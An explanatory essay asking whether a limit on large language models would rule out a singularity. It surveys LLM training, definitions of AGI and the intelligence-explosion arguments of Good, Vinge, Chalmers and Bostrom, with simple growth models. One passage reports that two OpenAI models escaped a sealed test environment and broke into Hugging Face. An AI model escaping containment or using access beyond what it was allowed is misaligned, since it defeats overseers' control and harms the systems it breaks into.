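# Whether the singularity depends on large language models, and what a ceiling on them would show

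## The argument from a limit on language models to a limit on AI

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text, then usually train further with rewards and connect to tools. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Many critics expect LLMs to stop short of general intelligence. Some of them conclude that all artificial intelligence (AI) will stop there too, and that the "singularity", a runaway transformation driven by AI that improves AI, will never come. That conclusion follows only if every other way of building AI would also stop short, a premise critics often leave out.

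### How developers build and run a language model

The network consists of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called a weight. Most leading models use the transformer, a design from 2017 in which a mechanism called attention lets the network draw on the most relevant parts of its input. A new network starts with random weights and produces gibberish, and training searches for weights that produce better output.

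Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. Developers gather and filter an enormous body of human-made data, most of it text, and cut the text into short pieces called tokens. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token, so a probability of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives an error of about 4.6. The program adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the error, then repeats the step on more text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model"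 has learned grammar, facts and programming languages, because they all help to predict text.

The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), or training by trial and reward. At first, people mostly rated the model's answers, and training favoured the kind they liked. Developers now increasingly use tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematical proofs and code. The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and the weights change so that successful attempts become more likely. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but adds that most of the models' knowledge still comes from pretraining.

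A model's weights stay fixed after training. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. It can also use extra computation on a hard problem before it answers, which researchers call test-time compute. Often it does this by writing a long "chain of thought", in which it splits the problem into steps and tries alternatives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference this makes with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until someone grinds it. A model without this reasoning stage answered "sugar cube" and invented a justification. A reasoning model considered and rejected a pencil and a candle before settling on the coffee bean.

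The last ingredient is software around the model. Developers give the model a memory, a web browser or control of a computer, and run it in a loop of planning, acting and taking in the result. Such a system is called an "agent". Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that progress now depends on this surrounding "harness" as well as on the model.

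Tools and long reasoning extend what a model can do without changing the model itself. Making a smarter model requires another training run. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. In *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter point out that the break-in did not change the models' weights, so the models learned nothing from it.

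By December 2026 the strongest AI systems do work that only specialists could do a few years ago, and some that no specialist had managed. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists several recent cases. AI systems proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many in computer-checkable form. They also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel. In August 2026 people still had a large part in AI research itself. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* noted that humans chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

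### General intelligence, superintelligence and the singularity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, but writers differ widely on which people it must match. Genewein and colleagues set the bar at the median human on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Sammons (2026), in *No, Artificial General Intelligence is Not Coming*, requires a system as competent as the smartest human in each field. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, quote the charter and complain that the term has no precise meaning, and Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, finds that it has drifted from its technical origins. A system could match the median human and still fall far short of Sammons's standard, so two people who disagree about whether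 LLMs will "reach AGI" may expect the same machines.

Superintelligence is a much higher bar, since it means an AI system that outperforms large organisations of human experts across nearly all cognitive work. Genewein and colleagues picture tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat such a group, and do so perhaps ten times faster. Programs that excel in one domain, such as the Go player AlphaGo or the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, do not qualify.

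An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress that feeds itself, as better systems speed up the research that produces still better systems. A machine that rewrites its own code would create this feedback loop, and so would AI that designs training methods, writes training data or runs experiments for the next model.

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it can describe a quantity that becomes infinite at a definite moment. Ordinary exponential growth never does this, because each doubling takes as long as the last. Growth that feeds on itself more strongly can. Suppose that capability *x* grows at a rate proportional to its own square:

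d*x*/d*t* = *k* *x*²

Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third three months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth and add that in finite systems friction normally slows it long before growth becomes infinite.

Most people now use "singularity" more loosely, to mean the transformation they expect from an intelligence explosion, whether or not any quantity becomes infinite. Riemer and Peter take their definition from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 described a point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and starts to improve itself so fast that people can no longer predict or control the result. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the word even more loosely in July 2026 when he said, "We are now, like,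 in the singularity". Axios observed the following month that the industry had not yet achieved full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly helps to build its own successors with minimal human guidance.

### The three steps

A "route" is any one way of reaching advanced AI, such as larger LLMs, systems that learn from their own experience, or brain emulation.

1. Large language models will stop at a level short of what an intelligence explosion needs.
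2. No other route will get there.
3. So AI has a permanent ceiling, and no singularity will come.

The argument is valid. If LLMs never reach the required level and no other route does either, then no AI reaches it. But the second premise is very broad. It must cover hybrids, such as an LLM joined to a program that manipulates explicit rules, and methods that nobody has invented yet. It must also hold indefinitely, because a route that took eighty years to succeed would still make it false. Without the second premise, the first supports a conclusion only about language models.

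The first premise is also more demanding than the common claim that LLMs will never be AGI. An intelligence explosion needs AI that is good enough at AI research, and a system might meet that requirement while being worse than people at other tasks. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that a scaled-up LLM unable to learn continually might still invent a method for continual learning, "because it's a researcher". Marblestone doubts that this will happen soon, but the possibility means that LLMs might fall short of AGI and still set off an intelligence explosion.

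Popular criticism tends to skip the second premise by switching from LLMs to AI in general. Landymore, in *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*, reports an essay by Benjamin Riley, founder of the venture Cognitive Resonance. Riley cites neuroscience showing that people who lose their language can often still reason, and infers that language and thought are different things, so a model of language is not a model of thought. That argument concerns only LLMs, but Riley extends his conclusion to AI in general. He grants that "an AI system" might recycle human knowledge in interesting ways, then adds, "But that's all it will be able to do." Pickering (2026) makes a smaller switch of the same kind in *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*, where the subtitle is about why "AI" cannot build itself but the text opens with the abilities of "current LLMs".

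The omission can be read charitably. Riley is criticizing the optimism of AI executives, who have staked their companies on language models. OpenAI, for example, dropped its video-generation product to concentrate on its text models. A critic needs only the first premise to rebut the claim that this bet will pay off. But it would be a mistake, for the critic or a reader, to treat a rebuttal of the companies' plans as a result about what machines can ever do.

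Other critics separate a limit on LLMs from a limit on AI, and support something like the first premise but not the second. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) denies that an LLM can set off an intelligence explosion merely by generating text and retraining on it, because such a loop contains no outside standard of what counts as better. The paper accepts that a model can improve where a standard does exist, as in a formal game with fixed rules or code that has to run faster on a trusted test. Its subtitle says the singularity is not near "without symbolic model synthesis", which means without systems that build explicit models such as equations, proofs and simulators. In *the last few months have been devastating*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls anyone who expects the current paradigm to be close to AGI "delusional",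 but in the same passage he recommends an alternative strategy that he published in 2020.

Whether a limit on LLMs would answer the best-known warning about AI also depends on the missing premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would destroy humanity. On the book's website, they answer the question *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?* by saying that this is unclear. They say that their warning is about superintelligence, not LLMs in particular, and that they discuss LLMs because these are the approach that currently works. They add that other approaches may get there soon even if LLMs do not. A proof that LLMs must stall would therefore not refute their central claim, though it might change the expected date of superintelligence.

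### Four positions

People who argue about the future of LLMs fall roughly into four camps, and only one of them accepts both premises.

Some think LLMs are enough to reach AGI. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the debate over how far text models can go is settled, and that "it is going to go to AGI". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is less sure. According to Transformer, he thinks existing techniques might scale up to AGI with some innovation, and sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

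A second camp expects LLMs to fall short and another route to arrive soon. The most prominent person working on such a route is Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who rejects LLMs as a path to human-level AI and has launched a company, AMI Labs, to build systems that learn how the world works from more than text. A timeline comes instead from the blogger Scott Alexander, who does not concede that LLMs will fail but asks what would follow if they did. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander gives a 25% chance that a replacement as important as the LLM, or even as deep learning itself, will appear within three to five years.

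The third camp agrees that LLMs fall short but thinks the alternatives are distant. The computer scientist Cal Newport writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away", if it is possible at all. He also distinguishes AI from LLMs, citing game-playing programs, protein research and self-driving cars as successes that owe little to language models. Newport expects a long delay, but he does not claim that AI has a ceiling.

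The remaining view is that no route can get there. The three-step argument requires this view, but few writers state it outright. Sammons comes close. He compares AI in general, not only LLMs, to a basketball player who dribbles better than anyone alive but cannot shoot, pass or defend. But his article says that AGI is not coming "any time soon, if ever", which does not rule it out. A reader commenting on Newport's essay does state the view outright, appealing to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about what formal systems cannot prove, and declaring that superintelligent machines "are not possible, by any definition".

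## What counts as a language model and what counts as a new paradigm

Whether LLMs will ever reach AGI depends partly on what counts as an LLM. People use the term for a bare text predictor, and also for a fleet of agents that write code, search the web and check each other's work. Four readings cover most of that range, from narrow to wide:

- a transformer that has only learned to predict text;
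- a transformer that developers pretrained on text and then trained further by reward, including the long reasoning it writes before an answer;
- the same model with tools, a memory and other copies of itself to work with;
- any system with a pretrained transformer somewhere inside it.

Each reading of "LLM" includes everything the narrower ones cover, so "LLMs will never reach AGI" gets harder to defend as the reading widens. Suppose AGI arrives in 2032 as ten thousand coordinated copies of one reward-trained model, with a shared memory and a proof checker, and a single copy falls well short of AGI. The claim would be right if "LLM" meant a single model, but wrong if it included agent systems.

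If "LLM" is read narrowly to mean a bare text predictor, though, the products that the leading companies already sell count as other routes to the singularity, and a sceptic about all AI must rule them out too.

Genewein and colleagues hold that scaling up pretraining alone, in which a model learns to predict text, will produce neither AGI nor superintelligence, and they note that many others have said the same. But over the past year, the later training stages, which often use artificial reward tasks and carefully chosen data, have started to use as much computation as pretraining, or more. A critic who thinks of a language model as a text predictor with minor adjustments may therefore be describing less than half of its training.

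People also classify agents differently. In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call an agent built around an LLM a "language agent" and describe it as a new kind of AI architecture. Most people would call the same system an LLM with software around it.

### DeepMind's line between evolution and shift

Genewein and colleagues avoid some of this trouble by asking how far a future system would depart from current practice. They define the current paradigm as the whole process that leading developers now follow, from pretraining to tools. They report a fairly broad consensus that this is not enough for human-level AGI. The missing capabilities they list include much longer working memory, sound decisions in interactive settings, and continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from its work without losing what it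 knew.

They call such additions "evolutions" of the paradigm, and think AGI will need some of them. A "paradigm shift" is a bigger change, such as a completely new architecture or a new procedure for optimising the network. Possible examples include networks of brain-like spiking neurons, analog computing, and pretraining by reward instead of prediction. They expect shifts to come mostly in response to a ceiling on what evolutions can achieve, and think shifts are nearly impossible to forecast.

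On this account, "today's LLMs are not enough for AGI" and "the LLM paradigm may lead to AGI" are compatible. Genewein and colleagues accept the first and leave the second open. They write that today's paradigm might develop fairly smoothly into AGI and beyond, as developers add components without replacing the core. They also allow that fixing some faults may require a major change, especially any that come from training on a large dataset collected in advance.

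Their distinction between evolutions and shifts is hard to apply to borderline cases, partly because it depends on what researchers are doing as well as on how a machine works. They count a topic as an evolution when a very large community already works on it with frontier-scale models. By that standard, an exotic method could change from a shift to an evolution simply because the big laboratories adopted it. Some of their examples are also hard to place. They discuss Mamba and S4, two designs that could replace the transformer's attention mechanism, among the evolutions, although a text predictor built on either would no longer be a transformer. They treat world models, which represent how an environment behaves, as an evolution when the models form inside an agent and as a possible shift when developers represent them explicitly.

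An LLM that learned continually could be counted as either a language model or a new paradigm. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argues that LLMs lack a continual-learning architecture, and that neither imitation nor reward training can supply one. If a laboratory built an LLM whose weights kept changing as it worked, this reader could call it the new architecture that critics had asked for, while Genewein and colleagues could call it an evolution of the old one.

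### Shared ancestors and families of algorithms

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asks how much of a new paradigm AGI needs, rather than whether it needs one. He measures this by the most recent technical ancestor that AGI and today's LLMs would share. The landmarks are neural networks (1950s), the multi-layer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer and the LLM (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022), and chain of thought with test-time compute (2024). A chatbot shares a very recent ancestor with another chatbot, but may share only a distant one with some other descendant of the perceptron.

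The test shows where critics disagree. In Alexander's account, Yann LeCun thinks the first AGIs may come from deep learning but not from LLMs, so the common ancestor would date from 2010. Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else. Alexander considers it very likely that AGI will use neural networks, because the human brain is a neural network, and probable that it will use deep learning. So "we need a new paradigm" might mean going back to 2017 or to the 1950s, and only going back to the 1950s would discard most of what the field has built.

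Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, sorts candidates for "transformative AI", meaning AI that would radically change the world, into six categories by type of algorithm. Categories A and B are LLMs. C is much broader, and Byrnes says it includes many possibilities that had never occurred to him. D, E and F are further from LLMs. *Summaries of top forum posts 24th 30th April 2023* (2023) reduces the list to three options: an LLM, something similar to LLMs or involving them, and a quite different algorithm.

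Byrnes defines an "LLM plateau-ist" as someone who thinks that A and B, "and usually also (C)", will stall before they become transformative, where "usually" leaves room for the disputed cases. He is a plateau-ist himself and thinks C is unlikely to succeed, but he is nervous about ruling it out because it is so broad. He considers E the most likely, and when explaining why, he says that the brain's neural networks are not "deep" in the way deep learning's are. The kind of AGI he studies is an agent that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan how to gain reward. Such an agent could belong to C, D or E, so two people could agree on how AGI will work and still put it in different categories.

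A reader's comment on Byrnes's essay distinguishes three claims that are easily confused when people just say "LLMs". The first is that the current transformer setup will never reach AGI merely by getting bigger. The second is that no transformer trained to model language will reach AGI, although a transformer trained on other data or for another goal might. The third is that no transformer-based language model will, although a language model with another architecture or training process might. Evidence that size alone is not enough supports only the first claim.

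### Five hard cases

The table applies Genewein and colleagues' dividing line and Alexander's test to five kinds of system. Genewein and colleagues do not classify AlphaEvolve or AlphaZero, so those two entries are inferred from their criteria.

| System | Language model inside? | Evolution or shift? | Latest landmark shared with today's LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model with the proof checker Lean | Yes | Current paradigm (a tool) | Test-time compute, 2024 |
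| AlphaEvolve | Yes | Current paradigm (search through a model's outputs) | Chatbots, 2022, or later |
| AlphaZero | No | Shift, if a general AI worked this way | Deep learning, 2010 |
| Transformer trained only by reward | No | Shift | Transformer, 2017 |
| Video world model built on a transformer | No | Either | Transformer, 2017 |

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The model writes the proof and Lean accepts or rejects it. The recent results that Genewein and colleagues list include a Lean-formalised proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed-ups possible with quantum computers. An enthusiast can describe Lean as a tool, like a calculator, while a critic can describe the model and Lean together as a hybrid of a neural network and explicit logical rules, which is close to what Marcus has asked for. The classification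 also depends on when Lean is used. If developers use it only during training, to decide which proofs earn a reward, the finished model runs without it and is an ordinary reward-trained LLM. If the model calls Lean while working on a problem, the two together are an agent system, even though the model's weights could be the same in both cases.

In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, an LLM proposes changes to computer programs, automatic tests score the results, and the search continues from the best ones. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices and better circuit designs for chips. Genewein and colleagues cite it as evidence that a search guided by an LLM can find solutions beyond the model's training data. The search needs both the LLM and the tests. If random edits replaced the LLM, the search would take an impractical number of attempts, and without the scores, the LLM would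 have no reliable way to tell its good ideas from its bad ones. An enthusiast can therefore credit the LLM with the discoveries, and a critic can credit the tests.

AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, has no language model, so it isn't an LLM under any definition. But Genewein and colleagues suggest that LLM developers could borrow its training cycle, using extra computation to improve on the network's output and then training the network on the improved output. An AGI built that way would descend from both ChatGPT and AlphaZero. Alexander's tree has no good place for it, because the tree gives each system only one parent.

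The two tests give their most different results for a transformer that starts from random weights and learns only by reward. It is a close relative of ChatGPT by ancestry, with the same architecture and no break later than 2017, but it is a paradigm shift by Genewein and colleagues' criteria because it learns by reward from the start and never learns to predict human text. Developers can also build systems anywhere between this one and an ordinary LLM by varying how much they train on text and how much by reward. This range has no technical dividing line, so someone has to choose where to draw one.

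A video world model learns to predict how a scene will continue. If it uses a transformer, it may share an LLM's architecture and general training goal, with video in place of text. The widest reading above, which counts any system with a pretrained transformer inside, would make it a language model even if it was trained on no text. Requiring some text in the training data would exclude such a model, but adding a few captions would then be enough to make it an LLM.

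### Winning by relabelling

In these cases, both sides can agree on every fact about the system and still claim to have predicted it. Suppose AGI turns out to be an LLM joined to a large world model and an explicit planner. An enthusiast could say that LLMs succeeded, because the system contains one and the project grew out of one, while a critic could say that LLMs failed, because the developers had to add a world model and a planner.

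*On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast* reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning puzzles, doubted that "LLM-based/LLM-only/Scaling-driven approaches" would solve them. This forecast is vague because the slashes join three different claims. If a reward-trained language model solved the puzzles by searching through many possible answers, that would count against the doubt about LLM-based approaches. It would not count against the doubt about LLM-only approaches if a separate program did the searching, and it would be little evidence of whether scaling caused the success.

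The meaning of a forecast's terms can also change after it is made. In a 2023 exchange below the essay, Byrnes wrote that reinforcement learning was necessary for dangerous levels of capability, and that training on human feedback did not count because it was only a fine-tuning step. Reinforcement learning has since grown into one of the largest parts of training, but the products are still called "LLMs". The success of such a product could both refute a forecast about "LLMs" and support the idea that reinforcement learning was the missing ingredient.

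No one can confirm by any given date that LLMs will "never" reach AGI. Byrnes also points out that another approach might get there first. Developers could then abandon LLMs, and the claim that LLMs never reached AGI would come true without any test of what they could have done.

A version that people could check might read:

> Before 1 January 2036, no system will pass the test below if its central network is a transformer that developers first trained to predict human-made data, mostly text. The system may use reward training, long reasoning, software tools, stored notes and any number of copies of itself. Its weights must stay fixed during the test.

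An independent panel for the test would choose 100 occupations that people can do entirely at a computer and write new tasks for each. The system would have to do at least as well as the median worker in every occupation, not just on average. Byrnes gives the example of a chess engine taking a test that is half chess puzzles and half sports trivia. Its score would stay at 50% however good its chess became. In June 2026 he withdrew the word "plateau" for a similar reason, saying that LLMs might keep improving at some things while remaining bad at others that matter more.

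This wording uses the agent-system reading because developers now build and sell agents. To check whether the pretrained transformer is "central", the panel could replace it with a simple text interface and run the test again. If the system still passed, the transformer was only a front end, and the result would not count as a success for LLMs. Systems that keep changing their weights as they work would get a separate forecast, so that neither side could claim them afterwards.

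To deal with the race, the two sides would treat the forecast as void unless someone had tested a qualifying system trained with at least ten times the computation of the largest model of 2026. They could negotiate the date, the multiple and the number of occupations, but would have to settle them in advance. They would also need access to a company's training records, because an outsider who sees only a system's answers cannot tell whether its central network was first trained to predict text.

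## What the singularity argument assumes about method

The best-known arguments for a singularity do not rely on LLMs, so settling the future of LLMs would not settle whether a singularity will happen. I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom made these arguments between 1965 and 2014, before the transformer existed, and none of them assumed a particular technology. Their arguments do require some method that developers can keep improving, but one method could meet that condition even if another failed it.

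### Good's machine and the early lists of routes

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

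In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills in a step that Good left implicit. If the first such machine is better at design than people are, it can design a better machine than the best one people could design. If people designed the first machine, it can therefore design one better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor.

Good offered "no blueprint" for the machine, but he guessed that it would be a very large artificial neural network that learned partly by reward and punishment. It would be fluent in ordinary language so that its instructors could teach it quickly. This closely resembles a modern LLM, but Good's argument doesn't depend on the guess. He allowed that the first machine might contain no neural network at all, and he declined to guess what principles later machines would use to design their successors. If neural networks proved unable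 to produce such a machine, he would have been wrong about its most likely design, but his reasoning about what it could do would be unaffected.

Good came closest to making an assumption about method when he discussed cost. A critic had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because it is easier to make people in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably get ultraintelligence for double the cost. He gave no evidence for this, and it would not hold for some methods. If the method were copying a human brain, for example, doubling the spending might only produce a second copy.

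Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) lists four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might merge closely with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge was confident that one would succeed partly because there were several. But the first three all depend on better computer hardware, so they are not fully independent. Vinge also thought that amplifying human intelligence might be much easier than building AI from scratch, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans.

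Vinge also described how the singularity could fail to happen. If the brain were far more powerful than most researchers believed, or if machines could not think at all, people would be unable to automate the design of better hardware. Hardware progress would then level off, leaving very powerful computers but no runaway improvement. In this scenario, machines cannot take over design, whatever kind of program they run.

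By 2014 the list of possible routes had changed but was no shorter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, discussed AI that borrows principles from the brain, AI worked out from mathematics, brute-force search with genetic algorithms, and the scanning and emulation of a particular brain. In the fifth way, people would first enhance their own intelligence, then build the machines sooner. Bostrom thought several paths should eventually lead to superintelligence if science and technology kept advancing, but did not know which would be first. He also described AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that would be superintelligent if it had enough computing power, but the amount required is physically impossible.

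### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers sets out the argument in enough detail to show where method comes in. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

1. People will build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
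3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.
4. So AI++ will eventually exist.

He expects the first step within centuries and each of the next two within decades. These predictions hold only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention. He does not count technical failure as a defeater, because counting it would make the conclusion almost empty.

Chalmers gives two main arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and the emulation would be an AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Chalmers accepts that critics can reply that evolution needed enormous luck or a history too complex to repeat.

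Both arguments leave the method open. Chalmers names brain emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming, and thinks only the last is unlikely to succeed. He also does not require the AI to be a conventional computer program. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that, in that case, engineers might build a machine that uses the same processes.

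### Methods that reach human level and stop

The second premise, that AI will lead to AI+, relies on what Chalmers calls an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces the first AI, people will soon be able to extend it, and doing so will produce AI+. Those last two steps follow from the definition, so the premise depends on whether the method that produces the first AI is extendible.

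Some methods of creating human-level intelligence can't be improved to create greater intelligence. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence every day, but Chalmers points out that having better sex doesn't produce geniuses. Similarly, engineers can improve a crude brain emulation by copying the brain more accurately, but once the emulation thinks as well as the original, further accuracy adds nothing, so even a completely successful emulation could stop at human level.

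Faster hardware would speed up an emulation but not necessarily make it more intelligent. Chalmers treats the two as separate, and Vinge illustrates the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. A fast emulation of a good scientist would still be valuable. Chalmers suggests that emulations could speed up research, or that people could modify them and learn from the results. His premise therefore allows for a method that is not itself extendible but soon leads to one that is.

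He considers machine learning probably extendible, because developers could improve the learning algorithm or let the system learn for longer. This is plausible, but he was writing in 2010 about machine learning in general, and his argument does not show that every learning method can be extended past human level.

### Is LLM training extendible?

Developers can increase what they put into LLM training. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation spent on the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. They also combine three yearly trends into a measure called "effective compute". Hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, investment grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three. The product is about 11, which they round down to a tenfold increase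 each year.

An extendible method also has to turn those inputs into more intelligence. Suppose each equal step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last. Tenfold annual growth in effective compute would then produce one step a year. If investment stopped growing, the other two trends would multiply effective compute by only 4.5 a year, and each step would take about eighteen months. If capability instead rose in proportion to effective compute, tenfold annual growth in compute would also increase capability tenfold each year. Genewein and colleagues consider both patterns, and anything between them, possible.

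Much also depends on whether training can still separate better answers from worse ones above human level. In pretraining, the right answer is whatever the human author wrote next. Researchers dispute whether this limits a model to human level. If it does, pretraining resembles brain emulation, because neither method can improve on a perfect imitation.

Reward training can avoid that problem when a program checks the result. A proof checker can verify a proof that no person could have found, and AI systems have already proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. It is less clear how developers would train research judgement or long-term planning beyond human level, because human graders may not recognise an answer better than their own. Training these skills would need some other test, such as whether an experiment worked or a plan succeeded in a simulation.

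Some gains also happen only once. Bostrom suggested that a machine that reached human level before reading most of what people have written could then improve very quickly by reading it. A participant in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online discussion of his book, objected that people had probably used up such gains already. The objection is especially strong for LLMs, because their training begins with reading that text.

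LLM training may therefore be extendible for mathematics and programming but not for everything people do. That could still be enough for an explosion. Chalmers restates his argument without the word "intelligence", using any ability that helps a system create successors with more of that ability, such as programming. If programming ability kept rising in this way, any ability correlated with it, such as the ability to do science, would rise too. He adds that the process could in principle begin with a system well below human level overall.

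### From one improvement to many

The third premise, that AI+ will lead to AI++, requires improvement to continue over many generations of machines. Chalmers supports it with a "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, a hundredfold improvement takes 49 generations.

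But if the gains shrink quickly enough, an AI may improve itself forever without becoming much more capable than it was at the start. Chalmers considers a first gain of 10%, followed by 5%, then 2.5%, and so on without end. Every machine in this series designs a better one, yet the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

Chalmers thinks shrinking gains may be the most serious structural obstacle, but he doubts that they would prevent an explosion. He says Alan Turing was not vastly better at design than an average person, yet the difference was enough for Turing to invent a computer while the average person invents nothing important. This is weak support for 49 successive gains. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) objects that one example from the early days of computing cannot show that returns stay high.

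Chalmers's argument needs only one class of systems in which each member can build a better member of the same class, as long as people can build the first member that surpasses humans. LLMs might be such a class. If they are not, his third premise could still be true of systems that learn in some other way.

### A simple model of growth

A standard equation shows how much depends on whether returns last. Let *A* be the capability of the best AI systems, and suppose that these systems do the research that improves *A*:

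d*A*/d*t* = *k* *A*^*p*

The left side is the speed of improvement. The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and *p* describes how that speed changes as the systems become more capable. If *p* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the speed of improvement, and growth is exponential. If *p* is below 1, doubling *A* less than doubles the speed, and growth is slower than exponential. If *p* is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, as in the earlier equation with *x*², where *p* is 2.

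Take *A* = 1 at the start and *k* = 0.5. For *p* = 1.5 the solution is

*A* = 1 / (1 − *t*/4)²

The bottom of the fraction reaches zero at *t* = 4, so *A* becomes infinite there. For *p* = 0.5 the solution is

*A* = (1 + *t*/4)²

which gives only 4 at the same moment. The table adds the exponential case for comparison.

| Time *t* | *A* if *p* = 0.5 | *A* if *p* = 1 | *A* if *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
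| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

At *t* = 1 the three curves are so close together that anyone taking noisy measurements of real AI progress could easily confuse them. A short record of rapid improvement is therefore weak evidence of whether an explosion will follow. Physical limits would keep real growth finite, but Chalmers thinks they may lie far above human level.

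The equation does not refer to transformers, brains or any other design. The exponent *p* describes the returns to research, which depend on how much more research a better AI can do and how much harder the next improvement is to find. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) presents Bostrom's own model, in which the speed of improvement equals the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If effort grows in proportion to *A* and recalcitrance stays constant, then *p* = 1. If recalcitrance also grows in proportion to *A*, the two cancel and *p* = 0, so capability rises by the same amount each year. Benthall uses a version of this second case to argue that a self-improving machine need not cause an intelligence explosion. Thorstad recounts one of Bostrom's scenarios in which recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that intelligence doubles for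 the first time after 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18.

A method can still affect *p*, because it affects what the next improvement requires. Benthall argues that a machine can improve its predictions only so far by rewriting its own software, and after that it needs faster hardware or better data. A system that can generate useful data in a simulation may get it more easily as it becomes more capable. Extra intelligence will help less if the system has to wait for laboratory experiments. The value of *p* could therefore differ between two systems with the same architecture if they learn from different sources, and it could be the same for systems with very different architectures.

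*p* can also change when researchers change methods. Suppose LLMs follow the *p* = 0.5 curve until *t* = 4, when *A* has reached 4. Researchers then switch to a method with *p* = 1.5 and the same *k*, without losing any capability. *A* then becomes infinite at *t* = 6. Someone who had measured *p* only for LLMs would have predicted no explosion, because each doubling took longer than the last.

A low *p* does not impose a ceiling either. With *p* = 0.5, capability does not reach 100 until *t* = 36, but it keeps rising without limit. It also rises without limit for any other constant *p*, even a negative one, as long as *k* stays above zero. For *A* to level off permanently, the returns would have to shrink faster than this equation allows, as they do in the series that never gains more than 21%.

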